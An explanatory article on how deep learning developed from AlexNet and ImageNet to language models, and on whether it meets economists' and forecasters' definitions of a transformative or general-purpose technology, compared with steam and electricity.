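# Deep learning since 2012 and whether it has transformed the economy

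## What was the deep learning breakthrough, and what was claimed for it?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programmers train neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. Researchers were experimenting with single-layer networks in the late 1950s, and by the mid-1990s banks were using a deeper network to read cheques. Deep learning became the dominant method in AI only after 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto used it to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Speech-recognition groups had already begun to use it. Researchers later applied it to machine translation and the game of Go, and since 2017 it has produced the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Executives and economists soon compared its economic importance with that of electricity, and in one case fire, though success in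 a contest is only indirect evidence for such claims.

### How a neural network learns

Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) compares ordinary software to a recipe, in which a programmer writes down the steps and the computer follows them. Nobody can write down the steps for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, so a neural network learns from examples instead.

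The network itself is a long piece of arithmetic arranged in layers. A photograph goes in as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

The units in the next layer do the same with those outputs, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. Without the cut-off at zero, the extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

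The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's pioneers, describe the weights as knobs that training adjusts, and write that a typical network of the time might have had hundreds of millions of them. The computer takes a labelled photograph, calculates the scores, measures how far they are from the right answer, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

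A network with one weight can illustrate a training step. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the network's answer is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the correct answer is 3 and the error is half the squared gap, the error is ½(1 − 3)² = 2. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so a slightly larger weight gives a smaller error. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from the weight raises it to 0.9, which changes the answer to 1.8 and reduces the error to 0.72. Training repeats this over many examples. In a deep network, a weight in the middle affects the answer only through the layers after it, so the computer calculates the slopes by starting at the last layer and working backwards, applying the chain rule of calculus at each stage. Several groups independently discovered this method, called backpropagation, in the 1970s and 1980s.

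Training produces layers of feature detectors that nobody designed. In an image network, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then to whole objects. Before 2012, engineers mostly built such feature detectors by hand, which took considerable expertise for each new problem. LeCun and colleagues expected many more successes because deep learning needs so little of this manual work. The same training procedure can be applied to sound, text or molecules, and much of the economic case for the method rests on that.

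### Why it worked in 2012

Hardly any of this was new in 2012. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes the winning network as basically the kind that LeCun's group had been developing for many years, with a few improvements. The big difference was size. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights. The 2012 network had eight layers and 60 million.

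A network that large needs many examples, and until 2009 no image collection was big enough. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, had started to build one in 2007. Li and a graduate student calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. The result, ImageNet, held about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories.

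It also needs a great deal of arithmetic. Graphics chips, which Nvidia had developed for video games, contain hundreds of small processors that work at the same time, and backpropagation splits easily into small calculations that they can share. In 2006 Nvidia had released software that let programmers use the chips for more than graphics. The Toronto team trained its network on two gaming cards, which according to Understanding AI was hundreds of times faster than using an ordinary processor. LeCun and colleagues report a smaller speed-up, 10 or 20 times, for the speech networks of a few years earlier.

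### The ImageNet contest

From 2010 Li's group ran a yearly contest on part of the collection. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and then tested them on 100,000 others whose labels the organisers kept hidden. A program could give five labels for each photograph. The main score, the top-5 error, was the share of test photographs for which all five were wrong.

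In 2012 the Toronto entry, later called AlexNet after its lead author, Alex Krizhevsky, had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. (AlexNet's error without extra training images was 16.4 percent, which some histories give instead.) Computer-vision researchers dropped their hand-built methods within a few years, and the error kept falling, as the winning scores in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) show.

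| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The 2017 winners describe their entry in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017). The organisers then retired the classification contest, since little was left to measure.

Accounts of these years often say that the networks became more accurate than people, based on a human error rate of about 5 percent. That rate comes from one diligent annotator, described by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' own paper. The annotator practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1 percent of those wrong. A second person practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong, and nearly half of those errors came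 from not thinking of the right category. Both labelled about one photograph a minute, though similar breeds of dog could take several minutes to tell apart. The networks did become very good at this task, but it consisted of choosing among 1,000 fixed labels, which few people are paid to do.

### From pictures to language

Deep learning had begun to improve speech recognition before the contest. In 2009 two graduate students used a deep network to narrowly beat the best existing system on a small benchmark, and by 2012 Google had put a version into voice search on Android phones. Progress continued through the decade. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), reports that the error rate on a standard set of recordings fell from 8.5 to 5.5 percent in about a year.

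For translation, researchers joined two networks. One read an English sentence word by word and condensed it into a list of numbers, and the other turned the list into French. LeCun and colleagues called the approach "rather naive" but noted that it had quickly become competitive with the best systems. By 2017 Facebook was using neural networks for more than 4.5 billion translations a day, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues still judged the best systems to be worse than professional translators.

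Go is a board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined deep networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its weights according to whether it wins or loses. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. A game suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can easily play it millions of times and the result is always clear.

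In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a design for processing sequences such as sentences. Earlier networks read one word at a time and tended to lose what came early in a long passage. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and scores how well it matches every other word in view. It scales the scores so that they add up to 1, then uses them as weights to average the information from the other words. A translation program built this way can use the relevant words of the original wherever they appear in the sentence. The calculations for different words can also run at the same time, which suits graphics chips.

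Language models are transformers that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The text itself supplies the right answers, so people don't need to label it for this stage of training. Bengio and colleagues had complained that systems trained on human labels were often brittle outside their narrow domain. But a language model can write, translate, answer questions and produce code, and developers can adapt it to a new job with comparatively little extra work. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made such a model available to the general public. By 2024 the largest models could have more than a trillion weights.

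### The early claims

The large economic claims came before ChatGPT, when the evidence was mainly results in image recognition, speech, translation and games. In early 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told a Stanford audience that it was hard to think of an industry AI would not transform "in the next several years", as electricity had done a century before. Lynch (2017), who reported the talk, also recorded Ng's caution that AI was "still extremely limited" compared with human intelligence and that companies were short of data and skilled staff. Knowledge at Wharton quoted the slogan that stuck, "AI is the new electricity", from another of Ng's speeches.

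Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, went further at Davos in January 2018 and called AI "something more profound than electricity or fire", as the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) reported. The academics Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used a term from economics, calling AI the "most important general-purpose technology of our era" in a Harvard Business Review article quoted in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *All Eyes on AI*. A general-purpose technology is, roughly, one that spreads across most industries and prompts further inventions there.

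Ng and Pichai both worked for companies that were selling AI, which is a reason to discount their claims somewhat. Of the three statements, only Ng's Stanford remark includes anything like a date. Pichai's has no deadline or measure, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

### Output and productivity

Economists would look for such a change first in output and productivity. Output is the value of the goods and services that a firm or country produces, less what it bought in to make them, with price changes taken out. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that remains after economists have accounted for extra labour and extra capital, where capital means equipment, buildings, software and the like. In growth rates:

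total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

The shares are the portions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers.

For example, a bakery might produce £8,000 of output a week from 400 hours of work, so its labour productivity is £20 an hour. A year later, at the same prices and with the same hours, it produces £8,400, so labour productivity has risen by 5 percent, to £21. The bakery has also bought ovens that increase its capital by 9 percent. If a third of its income goes to capital, the ovens account for 3 percentage points of the growth. The remaining 2 points are growth in total factor productivity. They might come from less waste or a better rota, or from a mistake in valuing the ovens, because the remainder also includes measurement errors.

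AI can raise labour productivity by adding capital or by raising total factor productivity. A firm that buys computers to run a neural network has more capital, which alone may raise its labour productivity. If the staff then find a better way to organise the work around the network, total factor productivity rises as well.

### Why a test score is not output

Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a deep learning system that matched 21 board-certified dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer, and they compare results like this with the weak productivity growth of the same years. The two do not have to contradict each other, as an example of a clinic with invented numbers shows.

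Suppose a dermatologist spends 20 minutes with each patient, 2 of them judging a mark on the skin. The other 18 go to taking the patient's history, examining the rest of the skin, taking samples, explaining and keeping records. A system can now judge the mark equally well. If the clinic does not buy it, nothing changes. If the clinic buys it and the doctor checks every verdict, each visit still takes 20 minutes and costs slightly more. If the doctor trusts it completely, each visit takes 18 minutes and the clinic can see 11 percent more patients, provided that enough patients are waiting and it changes its appointment schedule. If clinics like this one make up a thousandth of the economy, an 11 percent gain in all of them adds about 0.01 percent to national output.

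A more accurate system could save lives without changing any of these figures, so output is an incomplete measure of the technology's value. The share of a job that the task makes up also matters. The cheque-reading network was tiny by later standards, yet by the end of the 1990s it was reading over 10 percent of the cheques in the United States, because reading the amount was a complete step that a bank could hand to a machine. In the clinic, most of the possible saving lies in the other 18 minutes. An image classifier cannot save any of those minutes, but a language model that drafts the notes and letters might save some.

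## What would count as a transformative change?

People disagree about what would count as a transformation, though no one would count the extra 0.01 percent of national output in the clinic example. Economists usually ask whether AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. AI forecasters more often write about "transformative AI", by which many of them mean a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Some use a rate of economic growth instead. Deep learning could pass one of these tests and fail the others, so people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether it has transformed the economy.

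### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in a 1992 working paper, which they published in a journal in 1995. They gave such technologies three marks, which Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) set out in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* before testing AI against them:

- General applicability: a wide range of industries can use the technology as an input.
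- Technological dynamism: its performance or efficiency improves quickly and keeps improving.
- Innovational complementarities: a better version of the technology makes it more rewarding for the industries that use it to invent things of their own.

The electrification of factories illustrates the last mark. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central drive shaft, and the machines that used the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, but somebody still had to devise the new layouts. *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2017) traces Ford's assembly line partly to these layouts.

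Inventions like these give the makers of the technology a larger market and a reason to improve it, which makes further inventions worthwhile. According to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, this feedback loop separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones.

The loop may also fail to start. In an example with invented numbers, a chipmaker can spend £10 million on a better chip and will earn £4 million from each of up to three industries that redesign their products around it. The redesign costs each industry £3 million and brings in £5 million with the better chip, but only £1 million with the old one. If all four invest, each makes £2 million. But a chipmaker that invests alone loses £10 million, and an industry that invests alone loses £2 million, so everyone may sensibly wait. Both outcomes are stable.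 Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has the same structure, and a promising technology can remain undeveloped because each side is waiting for the other.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar gave another definition in a 2005 book: a general-purpose technology starts with much room for improvement and eventually has wide use, many uses and many spillover effects, meaning effects on people and firms other than those making or buying it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) adopted this definition in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*.

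In their 2017 review, the three economists list six characteristics of a general-purpose technology. It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, makes many later inventions possible, and contributes to economic, social and often political change. It also has no close substitutes, has a wide range of applications, and starts out crude. The list includes technologies with a single broad use, such as the railway, as long as most of the economy relies on them.

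Bekar and colleagues deliberately left faster growth off the list so they could ask when such technologies raise growth and when they don't. Their example is the laser. Shops, hospitals and observatories all use lasers, often for things that nothing else could do, yet lasers fitted into the existing economy without disrupting it. Jovanovic and Rousseau start from much the same three characteristics as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, but they also require a general-purpose technology to be important enough to have "a protracted aggregate impact". This requirement excludes the laser, which meets the 2017 definition.

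Some early models predicted that a new general-purpose technology would first slow growth and then speed it up. Bekar and colleagues object that the modellers built this pattern in through unrealistic assumptions, such as that everyone recognises the technology when it arrives and can predict its lifetime value. Most later models don't require a slump or a surge. Weak productivity growth is therefore compatible with the arrival of a general-purpose technology, but it is not a sign of one.

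### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a much stricter definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It could be able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could be able to perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, perhaps as a surveillance system or a weapon.

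Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other. For example, under the condition about jobs, a system that could do half of the world's paid work would meet the detailed definition even if governments banned it and the economy hardly changed.

Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who read the rough definition misunderstood it because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller. To make the scale clear, the organisation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

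Economists have borrowed the term and sometimes altered it. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with a definition that also requires the transition to happen over "a much shorter time period", a condition that isn't in Karnofsky's original wording. An AI-driven transition that took as long as the Industrial Revolution would therefore meet only the original definition.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish several levels of transformative change. A change counts at any level only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. The level depends on the change's breadth (how many parts of life it affects) and its extremity (how large it is for its time).

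| Level | Breadth and extremity | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Equally broad, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

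One indicator of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level is a rise in productivity across the economy. This level and Karnofsky's category are both called "transformative AI", but the middle level has a lower bar, so some confusion remains. If deep learning did as much as electricity, it would be transformative AI by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but not by Karnofsky's.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones and avoids the word "transformative". General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the digital computer bring broad economic, military and political changes, usually gradually. Garfinkel argues that AI is already beginning to emerge as one. It could become a revolutionary technology if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains, and its closest precedents would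 then be the Neolithic and industrial revolutions.

### Growth thresholds

A growth rate is easier to check than a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets the threshold at a year in which real gross world product, the world's total output after inflation, exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. If the previous year was the peak, this means annual growth of more than 30 percent, roughly ten times what is typical in today's advanced economies. Using the earlier peak excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If output fell from 100 to 70 and then rose to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36 percent but still be below the old peak.

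Most forecasts are far below that threshold. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) models a range of published expectations, which are easier to compare as doubling times. The doubling time at a constant growth rate g is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g).

| Scenario for world output | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% | 34 years |
| Trend plus 0.12 points | 2.19% | 32 years |
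| AI adds 7% to output over ten years | about 2.75% | 26 years |
| Rate reached in 2045 after a steady rise | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Rate from 2028 in the fastest scenario | 30% | 2.6 years |

The fastest scenario is based on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that growth could reach 30 percent or more by the end of the decade. Someone who expects 2.19 percent can also say that AI will raise growth, but the extra 0.12 points would be hard to detect in any one year's figures.

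A definition based on growth can also exclude the most drastic outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, has said that growth will probably stay at about 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly dies. If that happened, AI would have changed the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, even though growth never crossed the 30 percent threshold.

### Four historical cases

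The standards are easier to compare using technologies whose effects people already know. The table applies them to three inventions and to the Industrial Revolution, which was more than a single technology.

| | General-purpose technology? | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's level | As large as the Industrial Revolution? | World growth above 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No | Narrowly transformative | No | No |
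| Light bulb | Doubtful | Not classified | No | No |
| Electricity | Yes | Transformative | No | No |
| Industrial Revolution | Steam engine, yes | Radically transformative | Yes, by definition | No |

Nuclear weapons permanently changed how great powers think about war, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. They hardly matter by an economist's test, since most industries have no use for them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI could have a similarly narrow effect through mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, even without further technical advances. Productivity figures alone would not show such a change.

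The light bulb is a harder case. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of an invention that raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that electric light makes workers 5 percent more productive and takes 20 years to reach every workplace. Productivity then grows about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year for those 20 years. After that, growth returns to its old rate, although workers keep the 5 percent gain.

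The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a longer-lasting effect because it led to one such gain after another. Users redesigned factories and invented new products, and the equipment kept improving. Baily and colleagues admit in a footnote that the light bulb also had such consequences, since demand for electric light led to central power stations. Whether the light bulb has the third of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's marks depends on whether those stations count as an innovation it prompted or as part of electricity. The case for placing it at the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme is stronger, because nearly all work needs light and nobody could realistically take electric light away.

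Electricity meets every definition of a general-purpose technology given above but falls short of Karnofsky's standard. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone agree that electricity alone did not change measures of human well-being as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The Industrial Revolution would not meet the 30 percent growth threshold, which is about ten times the normal growth rate of the economies that industrialisation produced. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the revolution was a new method of invention rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. Whether AI will be "like the Industrial Revolution" is therefore a different question from whether it will cause explosive growth. A transition as large as the Industrial Revolution could take a century at modest annual growth rates, while explosive growth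 could in principle last a single year.

### Potential or realised effects

Much of the disagreement about whether AI is transformative comes from confusing what a technology could do with what it has done. All three of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels refer to an AI technology "with the potential to" cause the change in question. They chose this wording because nobody can be certain in advance what effect a system will have. This is reasonable for planning policy, but a system can qualify before anyone has used its potential, so their test cannot by itself settle whether deep learning has transformed the economy yet.

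Open Philanthropy forecasts when an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution becomes more or less "locked in", which may be long before most of it happens. It suggests that the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come.

If Open Philanthropy's suggestion is correct, three observers in 1810 could therefore have made different claims about steam and all been right. They could have said that steam could transform the economy, that the transformation was now inevitable, and that it had not yet happened. But the second claim would have been a forecast, and the observer could not have proved it from the output figures of the day.

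The same confusion affects the economists' category of general-purpose technology. Under Bekar and colleagues' definition, deep learning could belong to this category without having raised national productivity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, writes that AI may prove as transformative as steam or electricity but that its full economic effect will probably take time. Weak productivity figures today do not contradict that claim, because it is about potential. Whether deep learning has transformed the economy yet depends only on the effects it has already had.

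### Deep learning or computing as a whole

People also disagree about which technology they are judging. Agrawal and colleagues leave open four possibilities: AI may be a new general-purpose technology, an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, part of a broader technology of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) both compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and treats it as the latest step in fifty years of computing.

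How much credit deep learning gets depends on whether it is judged alone or as part of computing. An online shop's recommendation system may use a neural network, but it also needs the internet, a database of purchases and a warehouse that runs on ordinary software. All of these count if the technology is computing, as do decades of effects. If it is deep learning alone, only the neural network's improvement over the older program it replaced counts, and that is likely to be far smaller.

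Historians have had a similar argument about electricity. The economic historian Alexander Field objected to treating the dynamo as the crucial invention, arguing that the steam turbine made commercial electric power possible. Bekar and colleagues reply that a general-purpose technology is a growing body of knowledge and almost never a single device. They count dynamos, transformers and transmission lines as parts of electricity, and the steam turbine as a separate technology that complemented it. Deep learning requires a similar decision about what to include. Graphics chips for video games started out as a separate technology, but it would be odd to leave out chips that companies now buy only to run neural networks.

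The narrowest version of the question is whether the training method itself is transformative. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar distinguish technologies from what they call general-purpose principles, which are ideas that people use to develop a range of technologies. For example, knowing how to make a lever is a technology that uses the principle of mechanical advantage. Backpropagation looks more like a principle, while a translation program or an image classifier is a technology built with it.

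Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused a change as radical as the Industrial Revolution. Such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, together with other social factors. They suggest that AI may be unusual because one method produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. This makes a radical change more plausible than it would be from a single invention, but it doesn't show that one is under way.

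### Compared with what?

Any claim about a technology's effect compares the actual world with one that lacks the technology, and there are several such worlds to choose from. The simplest comparison is with the recent past, but it can badly mislead, because deep learning may have raised productivity even if growth is no faster than before. In a June 2025 draft, Baily and colleagues point out that the existing trend already includes the effects of earlier information technology, and that those effects are fading. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, has to outweigh that loss before growth rises at all.

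Suppose that productivity has been growing by 1.5 percent a year, and that 0.5 points of this came from older computer systems whose effect has now run out. If deep learning adds 0.5 points, growth stays at 1.5 percent instead of falling to 1 percent. After ten years, productivity is about 5 percent higher than it would have been without deep learning, although a chart of productivity growth would show no change.

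A fairer comparison would be with a world in which people use the next best alternative. Bekar and colleagues imagine losing electricity. Semaphore and a fast postal service could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace computers or electron microscopes. They suggest that the number of technologies that could not be replaced is a rough measure of how general-purpose electricity has become.

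In 2021 Vannuccini and Prytkova concluded, by contrast, that the economic system would not collapse if firms stopped using AI, because the older ways of doing most tasks were still available and in many cases more reliable. They were judging AI before ChatGPT, and each task that only a neural network can do weakens their conclusion. Even in 2021, it did not show that AI had no effect, since a substitute can be available but cost much more. Human translators could in principle have done Facebook's 4.5 billion daily machine translations, but nobody would have paid for most of them.

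Deep learning's estimated effect also depends on whether the comparison is with a world that never had it or one that got it later. Speech researchers were already using deep networks, so if the Toronto team had not entered the 2012 ImageNet contest, others would probably have shown their value within a few years. The contest entry may therefore deserve credit for only a few years of progress, even if deep learning as a whole deserves credit for much more.

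### Is the category too loose?

Critics of the term "general-purpose technology" say that economists apply it to almost anything. Vannuccini and Prytkova list candidates that researchers have proposed, including dynamos, recombinant DNA, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. Scholars also disagree about how many such technologies there are. Some recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote of "a handful" in every period. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is therefore a much stronger claim on the first view than on the second.

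Field doubted that the category of general-purpose technologies picks out the inventions that matter. The cotton gin arguably had a large effect on productivity with only one purpose, and the felt-tip pen has a small effect despite its many uses. Bekar and colleagues answer that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes. They accept that some important inventions, such as the cotton gin, are not general-purpose technologies. They address borderline cases by comparing their category to "monopoly" and "oligopoly", which economists find useful even though no exact number of firms separates an oligopoly from a competitive market.

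That is a fair defence of the category as a tool for theory, but it is less help in judging whether a young technology belongs. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no definite point at which it changed. They also mention hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough for wide use. In its early years, a technology that will spread as the computer did can look much like one that will not. Writers who cite steam and electricity as precedents for AI are comparing it only with technologies that succeeded.

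Economists have tried to replace this kind of judgement with measurement, with little success. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. If it was, later patents from a wide range of industries should have cited electricity patents often and for a long time. Electricity patents scored lower than those in other fields on all of these measures, and they concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions.

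Bekar and colleagues reject the result, for good reasons. Inventors of radios and household machines did not usually cite electricity in their patents, because everyone took it for granted. Many improvements in factory layout were never patented, and the study left out computers and communications for lack of data. But Bekar and colleagues also argue that evidence of this kind can never disprove that something is a general-purpose technology, because later research might find characteristics that earlier researchers missed. They allow only that the claim becomes "dubious" if nobody can find evidence for all six characteristics. Under that rule, the claim that deep learning is a general-purpose technology is hard to disprove and therefore less informative.

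Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that AI should not be called a general-purpose technology. They grant that it improves, prompts other inventions and has many uses, but argue that it was not widely used. In a US survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 percent of firms were testing or using machine learning. They also argue that AI is not a single technology that other industries adopt, because its progress depends on algorithms, computing power and data together, and each industry that uses it demands improvements in a different part. Carmakers, for instance, want chips that use less energy, while hospitals want algorithms whose results can be explained.

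They propose treating AI as a large technical system, a term historians and sociologists use for networks of equipment, organisations and rules, such as railways, telecommunications and electricity supply. Researchers who study these systems look for the firms and institutions that build them, the components that lag behind the rest (called "reverse salients"), and the momentum that makes a mature system hard to redirect.

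Part of Vannuccini and Prytkova's argument depends on how few firms used AI before language models, and later figures could overturn it. The contrast between "large" and "general-purpose" technologies is also weaker than they suggest. Railways and electricity are listed as both, and Bekar and colleagues already describe general-purpose technologies as evolving clusters. "Large" is an even looser test than "general-purpose", since they say a technology can count as large if a single sector uses it heavily or if many sectors use it a little.

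The idea of a large technical system is more useful for working out what is holding AI back. Before 2009, for example, the missing component was labelled photographs, and a better algorithm alone would not have made up for their absence.

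## How large and how slow were the effects of steam, electricity and computers?

Steam, electricity and computers are the usual precedents for AI. Economic historians estimate that steam, at its peak, added about 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in Britain. They estimate that electricity added about 1 point a year to American growth in the 1920s, and information technology nearly 2 points in the late 1990s. Steam took about 80 years to have its main effect and electricity about 40, so a slow start for deep learning would not be unusual. How slow its start has been depends on which year one counts from.

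### How to measure one technology's contribution

Growth accounting usually splits growth into the contributions of all labour, all capital and total factor productivity, but it can also isolate a single technology:

contribution = (capital's share of income × growth of that capital per worker) + (industry's share of output × total factor productivity growth in that industry) + spillovers

"Capital" here means only the technology's own equipment, such as steam engines or computers. "Industry" means the industry that makes the equipment or runs it as a service. Spillovers are gains that users achieve themselves, such as by improving a factory's layout, without paying the equipment's suppliers for them. They are the hardest part to measure, and most estimates leave them out.

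British railways between 1850 and 1870 are a simple example, using figures from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004). Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9 percent a year and railway profits were 2.1 percent of national income, so capital added 0.021 × 5.9 = 0.12 percentage points a year. The railways' total factor productivity grew by 3.5 percent a year and their output equalled 4.0 percent of national output, which added another 0.04 × 3.5 = 0.14 points. Excluding spillovers, the railways therefore contributed 0.26 points a year, or about 5 percent over the twenty years.

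British workers would not necessarily have produced 5 percent less without railways. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return, so only the productivity term is a real gain from the technology. On that view, the railways' contribution falls to 0.14 points. Crafts's totals include both terms, so they do not measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology.

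### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. The table gives Crafts's estimates of how much steam later added to British labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
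| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Nearly all of the gain from steam came after 1830, when the Industrial Revolution was already well under way. Until then there were too few engines to matter much. In 1830 they made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital and supplied only as much power as water did. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

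The main obstacle to the spread of steam power was the cost of fuel. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth, but they were not profitable in textile mills until a better boiler became available in the early 1840s. A horsepower cost a Manchester mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo.

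The total also depends on what counts as steam. The working-paper version, Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, left out steamships and estimated 0.21 points for 1870–1910 instead of 0.31.

Spillovers could make steam's early contribution larger. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) sets an upper limit by crediting steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. This adds 0.22 percentage points a year, which is far too high because inventors developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Spillovers may have been more important after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, supplied steadier power and made larger factories practical, but nobody has convincingly measured its effect.

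### Electricity

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known comparison between electric motors and computers in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". By 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery, according to David's figures, cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David attributed the delay to the way power reached the machines.

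*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system, in which one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran from these to smaller shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

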